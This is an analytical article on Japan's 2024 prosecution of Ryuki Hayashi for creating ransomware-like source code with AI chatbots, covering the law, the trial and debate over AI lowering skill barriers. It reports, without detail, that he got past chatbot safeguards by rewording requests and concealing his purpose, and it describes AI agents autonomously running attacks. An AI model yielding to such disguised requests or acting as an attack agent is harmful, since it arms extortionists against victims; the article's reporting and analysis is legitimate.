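# Japan's first arrest over ransomware made with generative AI (2024)

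## The arrest and what the police found

In May 2024 police in Tokyo arrested Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old former factory worker from Kawasaki, on suspicion of writing ransomware with the help of AI chatbots. Japanese newspapers reported that it was probably the first case of its kind in the country. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years, so he will serve the sentence only if he offends again within that time.

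Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a secret key. The attacker demands payment for unlocking them, often in cryptocurrency. Victims in Japan reported 222 ransomware cases to the police in 2024, according to the National Police Agency's annual review of online threats, *令和６年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2025). One attack that June halted a large publisher's web services and disrupted its book distribution. Information on more than 250,000 people leaked, and the company expected losses of over two billion yen.

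A ransomware attacker needs a way into the victim's network as well as the program. Among the organisations the agency surveyed, more than four in five infections came through the equipment that lets staff connect from outside the office.

Programmers write programs as source code, text that another program generally has to translate before a computer can run it. Because source code is text, generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images on request) can write it too. The generative AI in this case consisted of chatbots, which answer typed questions. The best known of them, OpenAI's ChatGPT, had been open to the public for only four months when Hayashi put his program together in March 2023.

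Most companies that run chatbots use safeguards, which are training and filters that make the chatbots refuse harmful requests. The security company Trend Micro's analysis of the Hayashi case, *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), includes a picture of ChatGPT refusing a plain request to explain how to make ransomware. OpenAI can also restrict the accounts of users who make such requests, or report those users to the authorities.

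### The sequence of events

The police learned of the program almost a year after it was written. According to Trend Micro's account of the indictment, prosecutors dated the source code to around 31 March 2023. The Mainichi's *Man accused of using generative AI to create virus in Japan 1st* gives the same date and adds that Hayashi allegedly used his home computer and smartphone.

Police found the malware while investigating a separate case. In March 2024, Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) arrested Hayashi on suspicion of fraud involving a SIM card. Arab News, citing the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, reported that he had allegedly used fake identification to get the card in someone else's name. Police then searched a computer and other items seized from his home and found a "homemade virus", according to *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024),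 Asia News Network's reprint of a report by the national daily Yomiuri Shimbun.

The MPD arrested him again on 27 May 2024, this time on suspicion of creating the virus. This was a re-arrest, which in Japan means arresting someone on a new charge after an earlier arrest on another. The Mainichi reported that the department's cybercrime control division announced the re-arrest the next day.

That one-day gap has led to some wrong dates. l33tdawg (2024), in *Japanese police arrest man after computer viruses created by misusing AI*, a press report reposted on a security site, dated the arrest to 28 May. The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems*, which carries the Yomiuri report with its dates written out, gives 27 May for the re-arrest. La Nación's *Arrestan en Tokio a un hombre acusado de crear un virus informático* (2024) contains a more misleading error.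 The Argentine newspaper, writing in early June 2024, said the program was made "last March", which a reader would take to mean March 2024, the month of the SIM-card arrest. The National Police Agency dated the program to March 2023 and the arrest to May 2024 in *令和６年上半期におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2024), the half-year edition of its review, and repeated both dates in the full-year edition.

Accounts also differ slightly on how new the case was. The Yomiuri and the Mainichi wrote that it was believed to be Japan's first. Jiji, in Arab News, paraphrased the police as saying only that there had been very few cases of enforcement over malware (malicious software) made with generative AI. These claims apply only to Japan, since police abroad had made similar arrests before.

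### What the program could do

Prosecutors described source code for a program that would encrypt particular files and display a text demanding a transfer to a cryptocurrency account, according to Trend Micro's summary of the indictment. This matches what police told the Yomiuri in May 2024.

The police have described it differently in their own publications. The National Police Agency wrote in both editions of its review that the program overwrites and destroys the data in files when someone runs it on a computer. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和６年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢について* (2025), a two-page summary of the year, uses almost the same wording but calls it source code rather than a program. None of these case entries mentions encryption or a ransom demand.

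The two descriptions may refer to the same behaviour. A program that encrypts a file usually replaces its readable contents with scrambled ones, so an owner without the key has effectively lost the data. But the program may instead have damaged files irreversibly. That would have made it poorly suited to extortion, because a victim who paid would have got nothing back. Neither the police nor the prosecutors published the code or a technical analysis of it, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Reporters mostly hedged. The Mainichi and Jiji both wrote "similar to ransomware", and *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) repeated the phrase "ransomware-like virus" from press coverage of the verdict.

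A Jiji dispatch in Arab News reported that Hayashi failed to obtain another program he needed to put his malware to practical use, and that the police therefore believed it had caused no damage. Jiji did not identify the missing program. It might have been something to turn the source code into a program that runs, without which the malware could do nothing, or something to deliver an already functioning program to a victim's computer. The national agency described what the program does "when run", which suggests that the police thought it more than a sketch, but they have not disclosed enough to establish that it was working ransomware.

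Nobody has reported an attack with the ransomware. The police knew of no damage, and CyberInsider's *Tokyo police arrest man for creating ransomware using AI* adds that there were no reports of ransom demands. A newspaper reporter quoted in FRIDAY DIGITAL's *A 25-year-old IT amateur man “abused ‘wild generation AI'* said there was no evidence that the ransomware had been sent from Hayashi's computer. The police have named no intended victim, and they have not said in their published summaries whether Hayashi ever tried the program on a machine of his own.

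### Hayashi's background and his statements to police

Hayashi was unemployed when the police arrested him. He had worked in a factory, and according to FRIDAY DIGITAL he had never formally studied IT or worked in the industry. Jiji reported that he was no expert on malware and had learned online how to put questions to AI tools. La Nación went further and wrote that he had no previous programming experience. That may be true, but the police published no assessment of what computer skills he had before he started using the chatbots.

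He admitted the allegation under questioning. According to the Yomiuri report in Asia News Network, he told officers, "I thought I could do anything if I asked AI," and said he wanted to make money through ransomware. Jiji and the Mainichi reported that he wanted "easy money". The differences probably come from translation, since the Japanese version that Trend Micro quotes mentions both ransomware and making money easily.

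These sentences reached the public through the police. According to La Nación, Hayashi confessed to NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, but the other outlets trace the same remark to police questioning, so NHK more likely reported it than heard it from him. Officers chose to pass on a sentence or two from a longer interrogation. That is good evidence of his motive but weaker evidence of what the AI did for him, because he could have thought a chatbot would do anything and then found that it did less.

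### How he got the code

Investigators told the Yomiuri that Hayashi had given instructions to several generative AI systems and combined the information he got back. He allegedly hid from the systems that he was making a virus. Jiji reported that the tools were free and online, and that he asked roundabout questions to get past their safeguards. After the verdict, Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* also attributed his success to repeatedly rewording his requests.

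FRIDAY DIGITAL gave a different account, in which Hayashi used a "wild" AI by an unknown author that had no safeguards to bypass. Trend Micro, drawing on press reports, wrote that he already knew about the protections on services such as ChatGPT and seems to have deliberately chosen less protected ones. The Yomiuri's unnamed sources also described chatbots that give out criminally useful information without limit, but as the newspaper worded it, they were describing what is available on the internet in general, not what Hayashi used.

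According to Trend Micro, prosecutors said in their opening statement that he had used an "unofficial version of ChatGPT".

Most of these accounts can be true at once. Someone who tries several chatbots may find safeguards on one and none on the next, so the man could have used both careful wording and unprotected tools. The unofficial ChatGPT could be one of the chatbots he used, and if somebody other than OpenAI ran it, "unknown author" would fit it too. The accounts conflict only when a writer offers one of them as the whole explanation. A user has no reason to hide his purpose from a chatbot that refuses nothing, though he might do so out of caution. If the man got the code by rewording his requests, then at least some of the tools had safeguards that failed.

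The prosecutors' phrase does not help much in choosing between these. An unofficial version of ChatGPT could be a website that passes users' questions to OpenAI's own model or an unrelated chatbot that borrows the name. Trend Micro describes services of the first kind on the criminal market but does not connect Hayashi to any of them. La Nación mentions WormGPT, a chatbot made for writing malicious code, only as an example of the tools that exist.

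Hayashi may not have needed an obscure tool. The National Police Agency reported in September 2024 that its technical analysts had obtained malicious programs from ordinary generative AI services. The agency did not name the services or versions, and Hayashi was working at least a year earlier, with the safeguards that chatbots had in March 2023. The Yomiuri reported at the time of the arrest that platforms such as ChatGPT had strengthened their protections, so press descriptions of what a chatbot would refuse in May 2024 are a poor guide to what one would have refused him.

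The name of the tool, or tools, never became public. At the time of the re-arrest, the MPD was still investigating the functions of the AI that Hayashi had used and, according to FRIDAY DIGITAL, where it came from. The department reported no results in its April 2025 summary, and the national agency reported none in either of its reviews. The authorities also did not release Hayashi's questions or the answers he received. Most importantly, they never said how much of the source code came straight from a chatbot and how much he found elsewhere, combined or corrected himself. The Yomiuri reported that he searched online for ways to obtain information illegally, so the chatbots may not have been his only source.

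### The six-hour claim

Many retellings of the case say that Hayashi made the program in about six hours. The claim goes back to Kyodo News, a Japanese news agency. Protos wrote that Hayashi "told Kyodo News" he had created the code in under six hours. *Hacker Sentenced for Using AI to Develop Ransomware*, an article on the security news site iHLS, later stated "just six hours" as fact to illustrate how AI lowers the barrier to cybercrime.

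The six-hour figure is Hayashi's own estimate. The police gave no duration in their published case summaries, and neither did the prosecutors in the parts of the indictment and opening statement that Trend Micro relays. He may be right, since copying and combining a chatbot's answers need not take long. But it is unclear whether he was counting the whole effort, including the time he spent learning how to question the chatbots, or only the final session. If Jiji's account of the missing program is correct, he could not yet use what he had made in that time.

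## The charge, the trial and the suspended sentence

Article 168-2 of Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime to create malicious code, whether or not anyone uses it. Hayashi could therefore be convicted even though his program had no known victim and may never have run on any computer. This virus-creation offence is formally called "making of electronic or magnetic records containing unauthorized commands" and carries a maximum penalty of three years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen.

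Japan's parliament passed the article in June 2011. In *不正指令電磁的記録に関する罪をめぐる一考察*, the legal scholar Yutaro Mieno traces it to the country's preparations for ratifying the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime. An upper-house committee asked the government to publicise the meaning of the new offence, and the officials who had drafted it responded with a commentary on the Justice Ministry's website, *いわゆるコンピュータ・ウイルスに関する罪について*. The commentary does not bind judges, but it shows what the drafters meant by each phrase. They wrote that the offence protects the public's trust in computer programs, much as forgery laws protect trust in documents. On that view the harm begins when someone creates the malicious code, so prosecutors do not need a victim.

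### What the prosecutors had to prove

Prosecutors charged Hayashi over source code, which Article 168-2 covers as well as programs that are ready to run. Its second item includes records in which unauthorized commands are "described", and the drafters gave source code as their example. Even a paper printout counts, but the code must be complete in substance, so that a computer could run it once it was converted into machine language.

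Hayashi had already committed the offence if the missing program in Jiji's report was only a tool for translating or delivering the code, but probably not if it was part of the ransomware itself, such as the routine that encrypts files. Prosecutors could not have charged him with attempted virus creation instead, because Article 168-2 punishes attempts only when someone tries to plant a virus on an unwitting person's computer. The court convicted him, so it must have accepted that the code was substantially complete. The two sides may have argued little over this at trial, since he had admitted the charge.

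The prosecutors also had to show that the maker intended the code to run on "another person's computer". The drafters read this narrowly to mean that he must intend to put the program where it can run on the computer of someone who does not know what it is and does not want to run it. A security researcher who writes a virus and tests it on his own computer, or on a colleague's with permission, has no such intent. The article also requires that the maker act "without legitimate grounds", which the drafters said they added to make it even clearer that such research is lawful.

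So Hayashi's remarks to the police about wanting to make money from ransomware explained his motive and were also evidence for one of the elements of the crime. The ransom message in the code supported the same element, since it would make sense only on somebody else's screen.

The remaining element is the act of making, which the drafters defined as causing the malicious record to newly exist on a storage medium. Their definition, written more than a decade before ChatGPT, does not require the maker to compose the code himself, so it should not matter whether Hayashi typed it or pasted it from a chatbot's answers.

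The offence of making a virus may not cover everyone who gets one from a chatbot. Obtaining or keeping a finished virus is a lesser offence under Article 168-3. The Justice Ministry's summary of the 2011 changes, *サイバー関係の法整備の概要*, gives the maximum penalty as two years in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen. If a chatbot had given Hayashi the whole program in one answer and he had only saved it, a defence lawyer could have argued that he acquired a virus but did not make one. Investigators said that he combined material from several systems, which looks much more like making one. The press accounts of the trial mention no dispute over this point.

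### The Coinhive tests

The phrase "unauthorized commands" is the hardest part of the definition. The leading authority on it is the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning a method of determining whether a program code falls under ...* (2022), case 2020 (A) 457, usually called the Coinhive case.

The defendant ran a website for sharing information about music made with voice-synthesising software. In September 2017 the defendant added code from a service called Coinhive. While a visitor had the site open, the code used the visitor's processor to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that help verify a currency's transactions and earn new coins. Coinhive kept 30% of the coins and passed 70% to the defendant. The defendant did not tell visitors about the mining or ask for their consent.

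Prosecutors charged the operator with storing a virus under Article 168-3, which uses the definition in Article 168-2. The trial court acquitted the operator, but the Tokyo High Court reversed that decision in February 2020 and imposed a fine of 100,000 yen. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the acquittal in January 2022.

The Supreme Court split the definition into two requirements. The first is that a program goes against the user's intention, which it does if its actual functions differ from those that users in general ought to recognise. Judges consider the program's name, any explanation that comes with it and how people might use it. The miner met this requirement because visitors had no notice of it and, in 2017, the general public did not know that websites could earn money by mining on visitors' computers.

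The program's commands must also be "unauthorized", which the court took to mean socially unacceptable. To decide this, judges consider what the program does, how strongly it affects the computer and its processing of data, and how people use it. The prosecution failed to meet this requirement. The mining slightly increased electricity use and slowed the processor, but not enough for a visitor to notice. The court found that its effect on the computer did not differ significantly from that of online advertising, which also runs without the visitor's prior consent, uses the visitor's computer and pays for the website. It added that mining is a way of keeping a cryptocurrency reliable and that society does not reject it.

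Ransomware easily meets both requirements. A person who opens a file does not expect it to lock all the others. The effect on the computer is also substantial, because the owner loses the use of the data, and the attacker makes money from that loss rather than by providing the owner a service.

Encrypting files is not in itself a crime, and many people encrypt their own disks. The drafters of the 2011 law made a similar point about a program that erases everything on a hard disk. Such a program is lawful if its publisher explains what it does and the user wants that done, but it can be a virus if someone emails it to strangers disguised as a notice from a government office. Hayashi's code included a demand for payment, so he could hardly have presented it as a privacy tool.

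Mieno argues that the Supreme Court's framework is still unclear, and notes that people had worried since the law passed that it would deter programmers from legitimate work. That criticism is fair for borderline programs such as Coinhive's miner, but it would have helped Hayashi little. His conviction also seems unlikely to be the "crucial precedent" that iHLS thought it might become, at least on the meaning of the offence, because a district court applied an existing law to a plain example of what it prohibits, and he did not contest the charge.

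### The trial and the judge's reasons

Trend Micro, drawing on press reports, dates the closing hearing to 1 October 2024. At this stage of a Japanese trial, prosecutors sum up their case and recommend a sentence. They asked for four years in prison. On 25 October, less than five months after the re-arrest, the court found the defendant guilty and imposed a three-year prison sentence, suspended for four years.

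Much of the foreign coverage draws on a Yomiuri report published that weekend, which Dissent relayed from a Malaysian newspaper. Pan (2024), in *日本首例!日媒:25岁男子利用AI制造计算机病毒,被判刑*, gave a fuller version in Chinese. According to Pan, Hayashi had already taken part in SIM-card fraud as a "dark part-time job", a Japanese term for criminal piecework often found online. He got the idea of making ransomware because he wanted an easier way to earn money and was interested in generative AI. He planned to demand payment in bitcoin. He also said that he lacked IT skills and could not have made the virus without generative AI.

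Pan adds that the virus would very probably have been used in a crime if the police had not arrested Hayashi over the SIM cards. It is unclear whether this was the view of the court, the prosecutors or the newspaper. It is plausible that he intended to use the virus, but Jiji's report of the missing program casts doubt on whether he could have, particularly since he had written the code almost a year before his first arrest.

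Only iHLS names the judge, as Takashi Kawase. The accounts broadly agree on his reasoning. He called Hayashi's motives "selfish" and, according to Protos, said they left "no room for leniency". Pan reports that the judgment said making a virus for profit carried serious criminal responsibility. The judge still suspended the sentence because Hayashi had admitted the charges and shown remorse.

These statements are compatible because the remark about leniency concerned the motive. The judge could find nothing in Hayashi's reasons for the crime to excuse it and still give him credit for how he behaved afterwards. None of the accounts lists the absence of damage among the reasons for suspending the sentence. A court would normally consider it, but the published summaries of the judge's reasons are only a few lines long and may have left it out.

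The same accounts do not mention an appeal. This means little for the first newspaper reports, which appeared within two or three days of the judgment, because each side has 14 days to appeal. But Trend Micro updated its article in May 2025 and still gave the October sentence without mentioning an appeal. If neither side appealed, the judgment became final in early November 2024, and the suspension runs from then until November 2028.

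### Why the prosecutors could ask for four years

Trend Micro and the Yomiuri both reported that prosecutors asked for four years, which is longer than Article 168-2 allows for a single count of virus creation. Unless that figure is wrong, something else must have raised the maximum. A simple error is less likely because both sources gave the same figure.

Prosecutors probably tried the ransomware case together with the SIM-card case that led to Hayashi's first arrest. After the verdict, Protos wrote that he had impersonated other people to buy SIM cards. Pan also mentioned the fraud, and wrote that Hayashi had admitted the facts in the indictment. But neither said that the court convicted him of fraud in this trial, and they may have been describing his background.

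Japanese courts often hear several charges against one person in a single trial. The Tokyo District Court's *Case Translation* (2015), an English translation of a computer-crime judgment, lists four joined cases in its heading. The Tokyo District Court (2017) sentenced a defendant to eight years for offences including using a virus, unauthorized access to computers and computer fraud. The maximum sentence for the virus offence alone was three years.

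Article 47 of the Penal Code limits the combined prison term for multiple offences to one and a half times the longest maximum among them, or to the sum of their maximums if that is lower. Fraud carries up to ten years and virus creation up to three, so the two limits are 15 and 13 years. If Hayashi faced one count of each, the court could have imposed up to 13 years, and the prosecutors' request was near the bottom of the range.

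The other charge could have been a breach of the law on identity checks for mobile phone contracts rather than fraud, since people who get phones or SIM cards under false names can break it too. The Chiba District Court (2013) dealt with breaches of that law alongside virus and spam offences in a case against an advertising company and its staff. A second offence with a one-year maximum would have been enough to permit the request in Hayashi's case. Increasing the virus offence's three-year maximum by half gives four and a half years, but the sentence cannot exceed the sum of the two maximums, which is four years.

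The one other way to lengthen a maximum sentence is the Penal Code's heavier scale for people who offend again within five years of finishing a prison term. Such people cannot normally receive a suspended sentence, so this explanation is unlikely.

The rules on suspension also help explain why the judge chose three years. Under Article 25, a court may suspend a prison term only if it is three years or less, and the suspension must last between one and five years. If the judge had imposed the four years prosecutors wanted, Hayashi would have had to go to prison.

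Other courts have also imposed suspended three-year sentences. In the Chiba case, the head of the company received three years, suspended for five, and was fined 1.5 million yen. Jiji Press' *Man Ruled Guilty for Sending Student to Myanmar for Fraud* (2026) describes a man who took a high-school student to Myanmar to work in fraud, knowing the boy had been kidnapped. Prosecutors in Sendai asked for four and a half years, and the court imposed three, suspended for five.

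Hayashi's three-year sentence equals the maximum for virus creation. But if the court was also sentencing him for the SIM cards, he did not receive the heaviest possible sentence for making ransomware. Japanese courts impose a single prison term for offences combined in this way, so the three years cannot be divided between the ransomware and the SIM card fraud.

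## Whether AI gave an unskilled person a new ability

Hayashi had no IT training, yet he ended up with source code for ransomware. There is fairly good evidence that AI let him write a program he could not have written before, but much weaker evidence that it made him able to extort money from anyone. The case therefore does not clearly show that chatbots removed the skill barrier, meaning the technical knowledge a person needs to commit a given cybercrime.

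### The argument that it did

Hayashi said he could not have made the virus without generative AI, and his work history is consistent with that. His conviction depended on the code being substantially complete, so the chatbots probably gave him more than general information about how ransomware works.

According to Pan, Takashi Yoshikawa, a malware analyst at the Tokyo security company Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions, said after the verdict that chatbots usually have safeguards but that ways around them circulate online. He said someone who misuses AI can get what they need for a crime without any relevant knowledge, and he thought it urgent to prevent this without making the tools worse for ordinary users. Yoshikawa was talking about AI misuse in general, and nothing in Pan's account suggests that he had examined Hayashi's code.

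Trend Micro called the case symbolic because a man with no obvious way of gaining IT expertise had made a malicious program. The misuse of generative AI that its article lists before this case was mostly faked pictures and videos, so using a chatbot to write malware was different. The company expected people who knew little about IT to find it cheaper and easier to make attack programs, whether for money or mischief.

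Trend Micro sells security products, and the same article recommends the kind it sells. That does not make its reading wrong, but the company relied on press reports and the prosecutors' statements and published no analysis of the program. It also changed its view of why the case was symbolic. In September 2024, Trend Micro's *警察庁「2024年上半期サイバー犯罪レポート」で押さえておくべきポイントは?* called the case symbolic because someone had misused a legitimate AI service to write apparent ransomware, although the company's earlier article said Hayashi had chosen less protected services.

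The National Police Agency was more careful in its review for 2024, writing that AI was thought to make it easier for people without expert knowledge to find information they could use in a cyberattack. It then mentioned an arrest for making a malicious program with AI, evidently Hayashi's. The agency repeated the point about non-experts in its review for 2025. This is a smaller claim than saying that AI gives unskilled people the ability to carry out attacks, and Hayashi's case supports it better.

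### The argument that it did not

No attack with Hayashi's program ever came to light, and Jiji reported that he lacked another program he needed to use it. If the skill barrier is what stops a person from committing extortion, he had still not overcome it a year later, when the police arrested him over the SIM card.

Criminals who could not write ransomware could also rent or buy it from developers, often for a share of the ransom, an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service. Other criminals sell stolen login details for companies' networks. The National Police Agency wrote that because of this division of labour, the person who carries out the attack no longer needs technical expertise. Reported cases at small and medium-sized companies rose by 37% in 2024 while cases at large companies fell. The agency attributed this to ransomware-as-a-service bringing in more attackers, without citing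 AI as a cause.

Encrypting the files also comes late in an attack. In its review for 2025, the agency described how an attack on a company usually unfolds. The attackers break into the network, gain administrator privileges and look for important data and backups. They copy the data out so that they can threaten to publish it, then run the ransomware and leave their demand. They still have to collect the money without revealing who they are. Prosecutors said Hayashi's code handled the encryption and the demand.

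A sceptic can also argue that, without a published analysis of the code, the public has only the word of the police, the prosecutors and Hayashi that it could do much.

Someone who thinks the case is important can accept all of this. The disagreement is about whether the program was good enough to use, whether he needed AI to get it, and whether being unable to write code is what stops unskilled people from committing this kind of crime.

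### Was the program good enough to use?

It is not publicly known whether Hayashi's own program worked. Source code can be complete in the legal sense and still contain faults that, for example, make the program crash halfway through a disk.

A beginner would struggle to find such faults because he cannot easily tell working code from code that only looks right. In a 2026 study of criminal AI, Trend Micro described a related problem with some recent malware that requests new code from an AI model while running. If a hundred infected computers sent the same request, the company wrote, they would get slightly different programs, and some might not run. An experienced programmer can test and repair what a chatbot produces. Hayashi could have taken the errors back to the chatbot, but there is no public record of whether he did.

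Later evidence suggests that AI-written malware can be good enough to use. The national agency's analysts had already used ordinary AI services to produce malicious programs, and in August 2025 researchers at the security company ESET found ransomware that downloads an AI model and uses it to write the ransomware's functions. According to Trend Micro, this ransomware matched a prototype that researchers at New York University announced two days later. But the people who made these programs were specialists who knew what to request and could recognise a good answer.

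A closer parallel to Hayashi appeared the same month. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that someone with little technical skill had used Claude to build ransomware and was selling it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller seemed unable to write or repair the main parts without Claude. This is better evidence of dependence on AI than a remark made to police, because Anthropic could read the conversations. Offering the ransomware for sale does not establish that it worked against a victim, though a seller whose product failed would presumably have trouble finding more customers.

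Hayashi made the program with the chatbots of March 2023, so it does not show what the models of 2026 can do. Even if the program was crude, that would not mean a beginner with current tools poses little risk. A good program would show only that the barrier to writing such code had already fallen by then.

### Did he need AI to get it?

Even if Hayashi could not have written ransomware without AI, he may have been able to obtain it elsewhere. In its review of the first half of 2024, the National Police Agency noted that toolkits for carrying out cyberattacks without specialist knowledge were available on hidden parts of the internet. Hayashi's part in the SIM-card fraud also suggests that he had at least some contact with people who broke the law online.

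On the other hand, a ransomware developer takes a share of the ransom and may not want to deal with an unknown beginner. The chatbot cost Hayashi nothing and he did not have to find or trust an accomplice, which is a real advantage even if it is not a new ability.

Later arrests in Japan have so far mostly involved teenagers, and those whose backgrounds are known could already program. If AI were turning unskilled people into cybercriminals, the arrests should include more people like Hayashi.

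In February 2025 Tokyo police announced that they had arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 in a case involving the mobile carrier Rakuten Mobile. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the boys had used other people's IDs and passwords to take out at least about 2,500 phone subscriptions from December 2023, and had sold them for cryptocurrency worth about 7.5 million yen. The 16-year-old led the work on a program that used ChatGPT and that logged in and signed up automatically.

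Commentators interpreted this case in much the same two ways as Hayashi's. The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) described an advanced program that the boys had created with generative AI, and warned that specialised knowledge was coming within children's reach. Trend Micro, citing press reports, wrote that they had used AI to work more efficiently and speed up the processing. That would mean the boys could already do the job and AI helped them do more of it. Too little has been published about their skills to tell which interpretation is right.

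A later case more clearly involved someone who already had programming skills. In December 2025 Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on the company that runs the Kaikatsu Club chain of internet cafés. According to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), he took about 7.25 million sets of membership information with a program he had created using ChatGPT. Jiji also reported that he had started programming in elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition.

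The National Police Agency describes his arrest in its review for 2025, in a passage that opens with the sentence about AI helping people without expert knowledge. A prize-winning programmer is a strange example of such a person. The same passage describes the arrest of a 36-year-old unemployed man in Osaka, whose group had used AI to alter a fake shopping site that collected people's login details. From these details he seems more like Hayashi, but the agency does not say what he knew about computers, and altering a website is very different from writing ransomware.

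In July 2026 police also arrested an 18-year-old over the café attack. He too had taught himself to program as a child, and he had once come third in a cybersecurity competition. The case contains one hint of a lower barrier. Adnkronos' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reported that the Osaka boy's program had circulated in a group chat, and that the authorities thought others might have joined in, including a boy then in the sixth grade. If so, a child of about 12 took part in a large data theft, but he used a program that a skilled friend had made and shared. That is closer to ransomware-as-a-service than to what Hayashi did at home with a chatbot.

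The same month, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old for allegedly cancelling 46,812 customers' accounts on the streaming service Bandai Channel in under four hours, according to *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*. Antoniuk reports in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* that the boy had taught himself programming, found the flaw in the service on his own and used ChatGPT to automate the attack. Hiru News quotes him as saying, "I created the source code for the withdrawal process myself." He turned to ChatGPT because his version was slow, and finished the program in another language.

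In the café and streaming cases, AI helped people who already had the skills. They also caused far more damage than Hayashi, who is not known to have caused any.

These arrests are a poor sample, though, because a teenager who broadcasts his attack is easier to notice than a beginner whose ransomware never leaves his own computer. The beginner has no victim to complain, and the police found Hayashi's program only because they were investigating a SIM card. Arrest reports therefore reveal little about how many people like Hayashi there are.

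### Is writing the code the hard part?

The Rakuten Mobile boys' program was useless without working logins, so they bought passwords from someone they had met on the messaging app Telegram. Police found about 3.3 billion sets of IDs and passwords on their computers.

A ransomware attacker needs access to the victim's network. Most victims in the National Police Agency's surveys for 2024 and 2025 traced the break-in to their remote-connection equipment. Attackers got in through unpatched flaws, leaked login details, weak passwords and careless settings. A criminal can buy that access and rent the ransomware. Someone who writes ransomware with a chatbot doesn't need to rent it, but still has to buy access or learn to break in.

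Home-made ransomware could still make policing harder. The agency wrote that international arrests of ransomware groups had greatly reduced attacks with those groups' programs. Such arrests work because many attackers rely on a few suppliers. If each attacker could make a separate program with AI, police could no longer prevent many attacks by arresting a few suppliers.

The number of reported attacks shows little sign of many newcomers. ChatGPT became available only in the last weeks of 2022. Half-yearly figures published by the MPD add up to 230 reported ransomware cases across Japan that year, 197 in 2023 and 222 in 2024. The national agency counted 226 in 2025, still slightly below the 2022 total. Jiji Press' *Ransomware Cases in Japan Hit Record High in Jan.-June* (2026) gave 123 for the first half of 2026, the most in any half-year since the data began in 2020, but only seven more than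 in the same months of 2025.

These figures cannot rule out an effect from AI. They cover only attacks known to the police, and they do not show who wrote the ransomware or how much the attackers knew. AI could have brought in new attackers while police operations and better defences stopped others. Still, if needing code had been the main obstacle for many would-be extortionists, three years of widely available chatbots should have had a larger effect on the figures.

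An early case from China suggests the same. Chinese state media reported in December 2023 that police had arrested four people over a ransomware attack on a company in Hangzhou, so Hayashi's arrest was a first only for Japan. Unlike him, the Chinese suspects had broken into a company's network and demanded a ransom. They reportedly confessed to using ChatGPT to improve their ransomware before the attack.

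All of this evidence concerns AI that helps with the program and leaves the rest to a person. By 2026, AI could also be used for other parts of an attack. Sasaki, a researcher at the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, discusses one reported example in *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策* (2026). In February 2026, press reports said an attacker had used Claude, with ChatGPT as a fallback, against Mexican government agencies and had taken tax and resident records on about 195 million people. The national electoral institute and the state of Jalisco, both named as victims, denied any harm, and the Mexican authorities had published no details when Sasaki wrote.

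A program called JADEPUFFER, reported in July 2026 as the first autonomous ransomware, is a more striking case. According to Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026), an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of tasks by itself) handled everything from the break-in to the destruction of data and the ransom note. When a step failed, the agent found and corrected the error within tens of seconds. In November, ScanNetSecurity's *Googleが報告、人の手を借りず AI エージェントがパッチから攻撃コードを自動生成* (2026) relayed a finding by Google's threat analysts that an apparently Russian-speaking attacker's agent had turned a published security fix into a working attack without human involvement. The operation ended in the theft of an organisation's data. Google's analysts knew of no earlier case.

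These reports weaken the sceptics' best argument, that ransomware code is no use to someone who cannot break into a system. That was a reasonable view of Hayashi's case, because the chatbots of 2023 answered questions and he had to do everything else himself. An agent that can break in, find its own mistakes and leave a ransom demand supplies most of what he lacked.

This does not mean that any factory worker can now do the same. In its 2026 study of the criminal market at the end of 2025, Trend Micro wrote that the barriers to entry had gone, but that ordinary criminals could not use AI at the technical level of state-backed groups. It expected steady improvement in 2026 rather than a sudden explosion. By August, the company wrote that AI had gone from an auxiliary tool to an autonomous attacker. Neither JADEPUFFER nor the case that Google reported shows how much a person must know to launch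 such an agent, because the published information covers the agent's actions and not the skill of whoever was behind it.

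## Whether existing criminal law was a sufficient answer

The virus-creation offence was enough to convict Hayashi, although parliament wrote it in 2011 without mentioning AI. It did not stop him from making the program, and the police found the program by accident. People who commented on his case, or on criminal uses of AI in general, disagreed about what else Japan needed. Some thought criminal law could deal with most misuse by users. Others wanted rules for AI companies, or expected the companies' own safeguards to prevent most misuse.

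### Punishing the user

Police have continued to use existing offences in cases involving AI. They arrested the 36-year-old behind the fake shopping site under the law against unauthorized computer access. They arrested the 17-year-old in the internet café case under the same law and for obstructing a business by deception. In its review for 2025, the National Police Agency counted 114 cases in which someone had sexually altered pictures of real children, using generative AI in 24 of them. Police made arrests or gave warnings in such cases for offences including defamation and distributing obscene material. The review's chapter on AI proposed no new offence.

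A clear official statement of this approach came in November 2026 from a Cabinet Office working group reviewing Japan's AI law under Professor Shishido of the University of Tokyo. It concerned AI in general rather than Hayashi. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a Japanese news site's report, the group's officials distinguished people who use AI from companies that offer it as a service. They wrote that criminal penalties and industry-specific laws could cover much of the problem for users, and they saw the gap on the companies' side.

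Do and Selvadurai (2025), in *Future Crime*, are less confident about criminal law. They argue that AI-assisted crime and ransomware are challenging the effectiveness of current cybercrime laws, and propose judging such laws by drawing on theories of deterrence, retribution, restorative justice and utilitarianism. They were not writing about Hayashi, but whether the law worked in his case depends on which theory is applied. It achieved retribution, since he admitted what he had done and a court punished him, but it did not deter him, even though the offence had existed for more than eleven years when he wrote the code.

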